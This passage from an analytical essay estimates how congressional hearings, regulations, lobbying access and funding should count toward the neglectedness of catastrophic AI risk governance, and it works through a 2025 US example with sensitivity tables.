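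Most problems get money, staff and supporters at once. 80,000 Hours scores these in separate columns and tells estimators to use the lowest score, which marks the most crowded column, because most of the resources will be there. (Its example is a problem with $10 billion and 1,000 staff, which it scores at 4, although its table gives 2 for $10 billion.) Under this rule, if a problem gets $200 million a year and its supporters multiply tenfold twice, the score can stay the same after the first increase and fall sharply after the second.

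| Active supporters | Value at $100 each | Score from the most crowded column | Score from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | $20 million | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 2 million | $200 million | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| 20 million | $2 billion | 3.4 | 3.3 |

Under the rule of counting only the largest column, the first 1.8 million new supporters make no difference, but the next 18 million make the problem look ten times as crowded. Adding the columns gives a smoother result, but it counts staff twice if the spending paid their salaries. The choice changes the score by just under one point at most, because the sum of three columns can't exceed three times the largest.

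The definition of "active supporter" matters more, and 80,000 Hours doesn't give one. At $100 per supporter, the 35 percent of American adults who rated AI among the most important issues for their vote would be worth $9.5 billion, for a score of 2.0. Counting only the 1 percent who named it as the biggest issue would give $270 million and a score of 5.1. For a worker paid $100,000 a year, $100 covers about two hours, which might be fair credit for someone who writes to her representative and goes to a public meeting.

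### Cost of production

The simplest method for hearings is to add up the time people spend on them. The 630 hours in the earlier example come to about $32,000 at $50 an hour.

An estimator can also start from published budgets. Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Funding* (2025), by the agency that does policy research for Congress, gives $194.4 million for House committees in 2025. The Appropriations Committee, which has its own budget, gets another $31.3 million. The Senate pays for its committees from an account called "inquiries and investigations", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and a Senate Appropriations Committee bill for fiscal year 2026 put $222.4 million into it. Brookings' *Legislative Productivity in Congress and Workload* (2024) counts 1,714 House committee meetings and 1,470 Senate ones in 2021 and 2022, which is 857 and 735 a year. So

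cost per meeting = ($194.4m + $31.3m + $222.4m) ÷ (857 + 735) ≈ $280,000

The $280,000 estimate is nearly nine times the one from counting hours because it includes the cost of everything else that committee staff do, such as drafting bills. The Senate's total also includes business meetings, which are usually cheaper to prepare than hearings. The budgets, however, leave out members' salaries, the cost of their personal staff, and committee employees' pensions and insurance. At $100,000 per working year, $280,000 is 2.8 working years, compared with about a third of a year from counting hours.

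Congressional attention also uses money and staff time outside Congress. According to Government Executive's *Tab for IRS Probe Is Estimated at $18 Million So Far* (2014), 250 employees of the US tax agency spent 120,000 hours screening documents for several congressional committees. That is about 60 working years, none of which appears in a committee's budget. OpenAI probably also spent staff time, though less, when both parties sent it questions about the 2026 breach.

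Some committees cost far more than others. The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Congress's January 6 Committee* (2022) reports that the House committee investigating the attack on the Capitol employed 57 people and paid them $1.6 million in one quarter. The Judiciary Committee spent $1.8 million on staff for all its business in the same period. A select committee on AI could be similarly expensive, so using an average cost per hearing would understate the cost of its hearings.

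The most serious problem with valuing attention by the cost of a hearing is that a committee's budget hardly changes when it holds fewer hearings. The Congressional Research Service's *House Full Committee Hearings* (2025) lists three full-committee hearings by the House Agriculture Committee in 2019–20 and 26 in 2021–22. The committee's budget was about $12 million each time, so the cost per hearing fell from $3.8 million to $470,000. Both figures are too high because the counts leave out subcommittee hearings. If an estimator recalculates the cost per hearing every year and multiplies it by that year's number of hearings, she will always get the whole budget back, and a committee that has almost stopped meeting will seem as attentive as before. She should instead use the cost per hearing from one year and adjust it only for inflation.

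Valuing attention at its cost of production also limits how much it can count. If every committee in both chambers worked only on catastrophic AI risk for a year, their attention would be valued at about $448 million. Adding that to $200 million of direct spending would lower the neglectedness score by only one point. Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026) puts the whole legislative branch budget for fiscal year 2026, including the Capitol Police and the Library of Congress, at $7.125 billion. Adding that amount instead would lower the score by about three points. Few people would accept that a Congress working only on AI safety would make so little difference, which suggests that the cost of officials' time is a poor measure of the value of their power to pass laws.

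### Price of access

A second method treats what outsiders pay to reach officials as the market price of official attention. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, write that interest groups were spending over $1 billion a year on lobbying Congress. That is about $1.9 million for each of the 535 members, or about $750 an hour if a member works 2,500 hours a year. The 30 hours of members' time in the example hearing would then be worth about $22,000.

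Campaign contributions give much stranger prices. Hall and Deardorff cite Thomas Stratmann's finding that farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by $180 per vote. At that price, the 218 votes needed to pass a bill in the House would cost about $39,000. That is implausibly little for a law, so the contributions must be doing something other than paying for votes.

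News coverage can be converted into dollars by estimating what the same space would cost as an advertisement. If 40 articles on AI risk each reach 50,000 readers, and advertisers pay $20 per thousand readers, the coverage is valued at $40,000. Public relations firms used this calculation for decades, but their trade body for measurement rejected it in its 2010 Barcelona Principles. Readers don't treat a news story like an advertisement, and the calculation gives a critical story the same value as a favourable one.

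Hall and Deardorff's theory explains why lobbying spending doesn't work as a price. Every legislator's office has limited time, staff and information, and must divide them among many issues. Lobbyists specialise in a few issues and can give the office research, draft speeches or a count of likely votes. This help lets the office do more without changing what the legislator wants. Hall and Deardorff call it a subsidy and predict that lobbyists will give it to legislators who already agree with them.

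Suppose an office has 1,000 hours a month and spends 10 percent of them on AI safety. A lobbyist then does 50 hours of that work for free. If the legislator's priorities stay the same, the office treats this as 50 extra hours to share among all its issues, so the total work on AI safety rises from 100 hours to 105. An office that spent 60 percent of its time on AI safety would add 30 hours, which makes it a better target for the lobbyist.

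Hall and Deardorff think lobbying more often resembles a matching grant, because the office has to put in some of its own time to use the help. If an aide drops 30 hours of other work to develop the lobbyist's amendment, 50 hours of help lead to 80 hours of work on AI. In these examples, an hour of lobbying adds from 0.1 to 1.6 hours of attention to AI. Other issues gain attention in one example and lose it in the other.

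The theory also implies that lobbyists can't buy opponents' attention at any price, since free research on AI safety is no use to a legislator who wants to block safety rules. It predicts that lobbyists will seldom approach undecided legislators, who may waste the help. Groups with no money for campaigns can still get meetings if their research is useful, so safety think tanks may get attention more cheaply than AI companies' lobbying budgets suggest. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes do try to change minds, but think this is less common.

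### The donor experiment

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman 2016) reports an experiment that directly tested whether money helps people reach officials. The experiment was run with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group asked 191 House offices to meet with about a dozen of its local members. All 191 representatives belonged to the same party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill.

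All the people who would attend had donated to political campaigns, but only some offices were told this. Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into groups of three with similar ideology, seniority and voting records. One randomly chosen office in each group received an email describing the visitors as "local campaign donors", and the other two received the same email with the visitors described as "local constituents". The emails didn't say that anyone had donated to that particular representative. CREDO staff sent one reminder and used scripted replies so that they couldn't treat the two sets of offices differently.

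| Most senior person who agreed to meet | 127 offices told "constituents" | 64 offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone in the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were hardly more likely to get a meeting, but they met senior people more than three times as often. Twelve of the 64 offices offered the donors someone at or above the level of legislative director or deputy chief of staff, compared with seven of the 127 offices that heard only about constituents. The difference at the level of chief of staff or legislative director rests on small numbers, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

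An analyst could use these results to estimate the cost of a meeting. If each request costs a group $500 in staff time, a half-hour meeting with a senior official costs about $2,700 when the request mentions donations and $9,100 when it doesn't. The experiment can't show how much access an extra dollar of donations buys, because the emails gave no amounts. It also provides little evidence about effects on policy. Only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, and several of their offices had never answered the request. The proportion who cosponsored was the same in both groups.

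The effect of donations on access may not extend to officials outside Congress. *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?* (Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez) reports a field experiment that sent freedom of information requests to municipalities in five states and found no evidence that donors had better access. But officials have a legal duty to answer such requests, whereas members of Congress can choose whom to meet.

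Even a reliable price of access would overlap with the consequence weight. According to *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of foreign lobbying, access is worth little to interest groups in itself and matters because it lets them influence the drafting of bills. If so, the price already reflects the influence groups expect to gain, and multiplying it by a weight for influence counts that influence twice.

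### Marginal effect

The third method estimates how much spending would have produced the same change in policy, which is closest to what a funder wants to know. An estimator guesses how much a hearing raises a particular bill's chance of passing, then guesses how much a campaign would have to spend to raise it by the same amount. If a $5 million campaign would add five percentage points, each point costs $1 million, and a hearing that adds half a point is worth $500,000.

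Both guesses are very uncertain. If the campaign could add anywhere from 1 to 10 points and the hearing anywhere from 0.1 to 1, the hearing is worth between $50,000 and $5 million. That hundredfold range corresponds to four points on the 80,000 Hours scale if attention makes up most of the total.

Decades of research on campaign money show how hard it would be to narrow the range. Kalla and Broockman cite a review that found over 75 percent of the studies were inconclusive or reached opposite conclusions. Donors often give to legislators who already agree with them, which makes donations look more effective than they are. Other donors give most to legislators whose votes are in doubt, which can hide a real effect. Hearings raise the same problem, since a chairman who schedules one may have been planning to back the bill anyway.

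### Expert judgement

The last method is to ask people who know both kinds of work, such as former committee staff who now run advocacy groups. An interviewer could offer each of them either one more hearing on catastrophic AI risk or a sum of money for their cause, then adjust the sum until they have no preference. If five experts settled on $50,000, $100,000, $200,000, $500,000 and $2 million, the ordinary average would be $570,000, but the $2 million answer would account for most of it. The geometric mean, which suits a scale that works in factors of ten, would be about $250,000.

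Nobody can check such answers against a result, and experts may overvalue the kind of work they do. An interviewer can at least test whether each expert's answers are consistent. An expert who says a hearing is worth two working years and a working year is worth $100,000 should value the hearing at $200,000. If she says $1 million, she has to change one of the three answers.

80,000 Hours relies on judgement too. It gives no source for its figure of $100 per supporter, and it describes the exchange rates in its companion table for scale as "considered judgement calls" that are extremely uncertain.

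The table sets the five prices beside each other.

| Method | Value of one hearing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of production, from hours | $32,000 | Assumed hours |
| Cost of production, from budgets | $280,000 | Published budgets and counts of meetings |
| Price of access | $22,000 | Lobbying outlays and assumed hours |
| Marginal effect | $500,000 | Invented effects |
| Expert judgement | $250,000 | Invented answers |

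The last two figures are close to the budget figure, but that isn't evidence for it, because different examples would have given different values. Only the $280,000 comes entirely from published numbers, so it is a reasonable central price, with about $30,000 as a low value and $500,000 as a high one. The estimator still has to exclude the salaries of any advocates already counted.

### Objections to any price

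Dividing a budget by the number of hearings gives an average cost, which can be far from the value of one more hearing. Committee staff are already on the payroll, so an extra hearing costs Congress little. Its value could be much higher if it is the first in which members hear how people might lose control of AI, or close to zero if it is the twentieth. A rate based on average cost may still be good enough for estimating how many resources a problem gets now, but not for deciding whether a funder should pay for work that leads to more hearings.

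Nobody can buy as much attention as they like, either. At $280,000 a hearing, $28 million is equivalent to 100 hearings, but no foundation could get that many by offering the money. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, half of the offices refused to meet the donors at all. Congress also has time for only a limited number of hearings. At the same rate, a problem would need about 360 hearings a year to match $100 million of spending, more than a fifth of all the committee meetings the two chambers hold. To match $1 billion, it would need more than twice as many meetings as they hold.

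A single figure also doesn't show whether attention helps or harms. A net value of $1.1 million could come from four quiet hearings or sixteen fiercely contested ones. Nor does it show whether chief executives testified under oath at a hearing or three companies described their products.

### Is a rough price enough?

Defenders of conversion can reply that the neglectedness score is logarithmic, so an estimator only needs the right order of magnitude. For example, if direct spending is $200 million and she values political attention at $10 million, the score falls by 0.3 points if the true value of attention is ten times higher, and by 1.5 points if it is a hundred times higher. Both changes are within the three-point gap that 80,000 Hours regards as a close call.

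This defence works well when attention is a small part of the total. It fails when attention is the larger part, because a tenfold error in the price then moves the score by nearly two points. The correction matters most for problems with little dedicated funding and a great deal of political attention, so the price has to be much more accurate for them. The defence also covers only errors of size. If most of the attention is hostile, a positive estimate has the wrong sign, and rounding cannot fix that.

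Analysts can instead report attention beside the money without converting it. They might list $200 million in direct spending, seven units of elite attention that supports safety measures, two units that oppose them, and the share of voters who make AI a priority. Readers can then apply their own conversion rates and see support and opposition separately. But the three-factor formula needs one number for resources, so a reader who compares AI with malaria will have to convert the attention herself, perhaps without noticing the rate she uses.

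An estimator can reduce that problem by working out how many dollars a unit of attention would have to be worth to change a decision. With $200 million of direct spending and a net five units of attention, the attention would have to add $1.8 billion to lower the score by two points, or $360 million per unit. That is more than the Senate spends on all its committees in a year. An estimator who finds that figure absurd can leave attention out of the money total without settling what a hearing is worth, though one who thinks a single hearing could lead to a treaty may not find it absurd.

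## A worked estimate for the United States

The latest full year with figures for nearly every input is 2025. Stanford HAI counted that year's AI witnesses and regulations, the documents that Hung and colleagues studied run to January 2026, and most large funders have reported their giving. A single year covers only part of the work behind a policy measure, since some of the laws in those documents took up to 664 days to go from proposal to enactment.

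### People working directly on the problem

Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated that about 400 people worldwide were doing so, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. He combined three counts, one from a database of AI safety organisations and two from other researchers' estimates. The three counts for governance and strategy were 151, 100 and 81 people, with a geometric mean of about 107. He excluded people still in training and anyone whose work helps only indirectly.

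The field has grown since then. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* says that "probably around 1,000" people work on AI alignment and control, and that many other risks from AI have only tens of people working on them. In 2025, 115 organisations had about 1,100 relevant staff, with 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy.

The figure of 1,100 rests on web searches and rough guesses about each organisation, and some counts seem too low and others too high. One technical lab is listed with 10 people, although a member says it has about 18. A Cambridge research centre is listed with 25, although an employee says that perhaps a quarter of its work concerns advanced AI. The apparent rise in governance staff from 107 to 500 is probably too steep, because the newer list includes broad research institutes and 50 officials at the EU's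 AI Office.

Job titles on organisations' websites and LinkedIn pages in 2025 suggest that the United States had 202.5 full-time governance researchers and 55.75 advocates, which gives the ratio of 3.6 to one that Segerie uses. The figures divide managers and support staff between the two groups, and exclude government employees, technical researchers and British institutes that also write about American policy. The head of an advocacy group compiled them. He wanted more people to move into advocacy, and left out his own staff of ten. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. It would fall further if every researcher also spent a tenth of their time on advocacy, at half the effectiveness of a specialist.

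### Money going directly to the problem

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grantmaking platform Manifund updates regularly, lists 13 funders with their giving in 2025 and expected giving in 2026. The 2025 figures total about $566 million, of which $409 million came from Coefficient Giving. Manifund took most of the numbers from public grant lists and announcements, and describes many of them as best guesses.

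The total is too high in some ways and too low in others. Part of Coefficient Giving's share comes from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. The total also counts some money twice, because one funder on the list gives to another. But it leaves out grants that funders don't publish, the safety teams inside AI companies, and government bodies that test models.

Expected giving for 2026 is about $1.85 billion, more than three times as much. This includes $1 billion that Coefficient Giving plans to spend on AI and biosecurity together, and an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by 1 November.

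The total could soon be much larger. TNW, a technology news site, reports a projection that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees could together give about $37 billion a year to all causes. Five percent of that would equal everything the 13 funders expect to give in 2026.

### Choosing a baseline

The table shows each possible baseline's score on the 80,000 Hours scale, where a worker counts as $100,000 and a higher score means a more neglected problem.

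| Baseline | Size | Neglectedness score |
|---|---|---|
| Governance researchers and advocates, United States, 2025 | 258 people | 7.2 |
| Governance, policy and advocacy staff, worldwide, 2025 | 500 people | 6.6 |
| All staff, worldwide, 2025 | 1,100 people | 5.9 |
| Grants from 13 funders, 2025 | $566 million | 4.5 |
| Expected grants from 13 funders, 2026 | $1.85 billion | 3.5 |

The first row is the best match for federal attention, because the others include technical research or work in other countries. Grants are hard to narrow to American governance because funders don't publish how much of their money goes to it. Another reason to count people is that staff time is the main limit on the growth of Coefficient Giving's catastrophic risk team, as its head writes in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

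At $100,000 each, the 258 people cost $25.8 million. With Washington salaries and overheads, their true cost may be twice that. The low figure is still useful because political attention is most likely to change the score when the baseline is small.

### The inputs

| Input | Value | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI hearings | 26 | 102 witnesses, at about four a hearing | Derived |
| AI regulations and executive orders | 58 | Stanford HAI's count | Published |
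| AI bills | Left out | No 2025 count | Gap |
| Risk share, low setting | 7% | Documents with good coverage of cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Derived |
| Risk share, middle setting | 18% | Documents that mention dangerous capabilities | Derived |
| Risk share, high setting | 100% | Everything about AI counts | Upper limit |
| Consequence weight of a hearing | 1 | The price is for an average hearing | Definition |
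| Consequence weight of a regulation | 2 | None | Guess |
| Price of an event with a weight of 1 | $280,000 | Committee budgets divided by meetings | Derived |
| Direct work | $25.8 million | 258 people at $100,000 | Derived |

Leaving out bills matters less because the committee budgets behind the $280,000 figure already pay for much of the work on them. Those budgets don't cover outside witnesses, so none of the 258 people is counted twice. The weakest assumption is that hearings and regulations have the same mix of subjects as the 684 documents, which include bills that did not advance. Using the cost of a hearing for regulations is also a guess.

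With these inputs,

attention = (26 × 1 + 58 × 2) × risk share × $280,000 = 142 × risk share × $280,000

### Three settings

| Setting | Value of attention | Working years | Neglectedness score | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 0 | 0 | 7.2 | |
| Low | $2.8 million | 28 | 7.1 | 0.09 |
| Middle | $7.2 million | 72 | 7.0 | 0.21 |
| High | $39.8 million | 398 | 6.4 | 0.81 |

If returns are logarithmic, these falls mean an extra worker does 10, 22 and 61 percent less good than the staff count alone implies. All three reductions are much smaller than the three-point gap that 80,000 Hours treats as a close call.

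The middle setting still adds 72 working years, more than the combined time of all 56 full-time American advocates. The high setting is an upper limit, not a reasonable estimate, because it counts hearings on school chatbots as attention to catastrophe but counts only staff who work on AI governance.

### The inputs that matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

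| Input | Range | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk share | 7% to 100% | 0.09 to 0.81 |
| Weight of a regulation | 1 to 7 | 0.13 to 0.53 |
| Price | $30,000 to $500,000 | 0.03 to 0.35 |
| Witnesses per hearing | 5 to 3 | 0.20 to 0.22 |

The upper weight of 7 comes from the earlier example of legislative effectiveness scores, in which a law earned about seven times as many points as a bill that got no further than committee.

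Of the inputs on attention, the risk share moves the score most, mainly because its upper limit is 100 percent. If an event must mention catastrophic risk to count, the share can be at most about 40 percent and the score can fall by at most 0.42 points. In that case, the weight of a regulation, which is a pure guess, matters slightly more than the risk share. The number of hearings hardly matters, so finding out whether Congress held 20 or 34 AI hearings in 2025 isn't worth much effort.

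The choice of baseline affects the score more than any of these. Replacing American governance staff with the grants that funders expect to make worldwide in 2026 lowers the score by 3.7 points, more than four times the effect of the high setting. Much of that difference comes from widening the problem to include technical research, but direct funding for American policy is growing too. Coefficient Giving's job advertisement *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* says that each new grantmaker should allocate tens of millions of dollars a year. Two grantmakers giving $30 million each would lower the score by about one point, more than all the AI hearings and regulations of 2025 combined.

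### Regulations that work against safety

All the settings so far treat every regulation as helpful, which was clearly wrong for 2025. Stanford HAI describes seven of that year's 58 regulations in detail. One was the short-lived export rule on model weights. Two, the order to remove barriers to American AI and the order against state AI laws, worked against safety rules. The other four dealt with transfers of personal data, sites for data centres, AI in schools and exports of American AI technology.

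Suppose the regulations bearing on catastrophic risk split the same way, with two hostile ones for every helpful one. In the middle setting, about 10 of the 58 regulations bear on it, and with a weight of 2 they contribute a net −7 units. Hearings add 4.7 units if all of them help. The total is then about −2.3 units, which changes the value of attention from $7.2 million to −$0.6 million.

Stanford HAI chose the seven because they were notable, so they are weak evidence about the other 51. The hearings may not all have helped either. But the example shows that the sign of the total is less certain than its rough size. An estimate of $7.2 million of attention to safety may describe a year in which the federal government did slightly more to weaken safety rules than to strengthen them.

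### Attention that raises the return on other work

If attention makes dedicated work more productive, it belongs under solvability rather than neglectedness. On the 80,000 Hours solvability scale, a problem scores 4 if doubling direct effort would solve 1 percent of it, and 6 if doubling would solve 10 percent.

This approach requires comparing two years. The number of witnesses at AI hearings rose from 18 in 2022 to 102 in 2025, a factor of 5.7. With the exponent of 0.3 used earlier, this increase makes an extra worker 68 percent more valuable. If doubling direct effort would have solved 1 percent of the problem at 2022 levels of attention, it would solve about 1.7 percent at 2025 levels, and the solvability score would rise by 0.45 points.

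Attention may also replace staff, or do both at once. The table shows how the value of an extra worker changes between the two years under each assumption. It keeps the number of staff at 258 and assumes that all kinds of attention grew as fast as the number of witnesses.

| Setting | Attention only replaces work | Attention only raises returns | Attention does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −8% | +68% | +55% |
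| Middle | −18% | +68% | +38% |
| High | −50% | +68% | −16% |

In the middle setting, the same hearings and regulations can make an extra worker 18 percent less valuable or 68 percent more valuable. When attention has both effects, the net effect is positive only if the exponent is above about 0.11 in the middle setting, or about 0.40 in the high setting. Nobody has measured the exponent for AI policy.

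Funding provides a little evidence. If attention made work on AI safety look more promising, we might expect new donors. But the July edition of *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted that the large funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and that the rising prominence of AI had not yet brought in much money from new donors. Donors may be slow to respond, though, and they aren't necessarily good judges of whether a policy adviser has become more useful.

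### Robust results and artefacts

The most robust result is that attention priced at its production cost can't make the governance of catastrophic AI risk look crowded. Even with a risk share of 100 percent, a weight of 7 for every regulation and a price of $500,000, the federal attention of 2025 comes to $216 million and lowers the score by 1.9 points. A larger baseline would shrink the effect further. The choice of baseline also matters more than the choice of setting.

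The first conclusion depends on pricing attention at its cost. To lower the score by three points, a hearing would have to be worth about $31 million in the middle setting, or $5.6 million in the high one. The marginal-effect method gave values of up to $5 million with invented but not absurd inputs. Someone who thinks a single hearing can noticeably raise the chance of a major law therefore can't rely on this conclusion, although they would also have to explain why they treat every AI hearing as if it were about catastrophe.

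The other outputs follow from the chosen rates. The 72 working years in the middle setting would become about eight at a price of $30,000 and 128 at $500,000. The exact falls in the score depend on the guess that a regulation counts twice as much as a hearing, and on valuing a worker at $100,000. In this estimate, whether attention makes an extra worker more or less valuable depends almost entirely on the exponent and on what is counted as attention to catastrophic risk.
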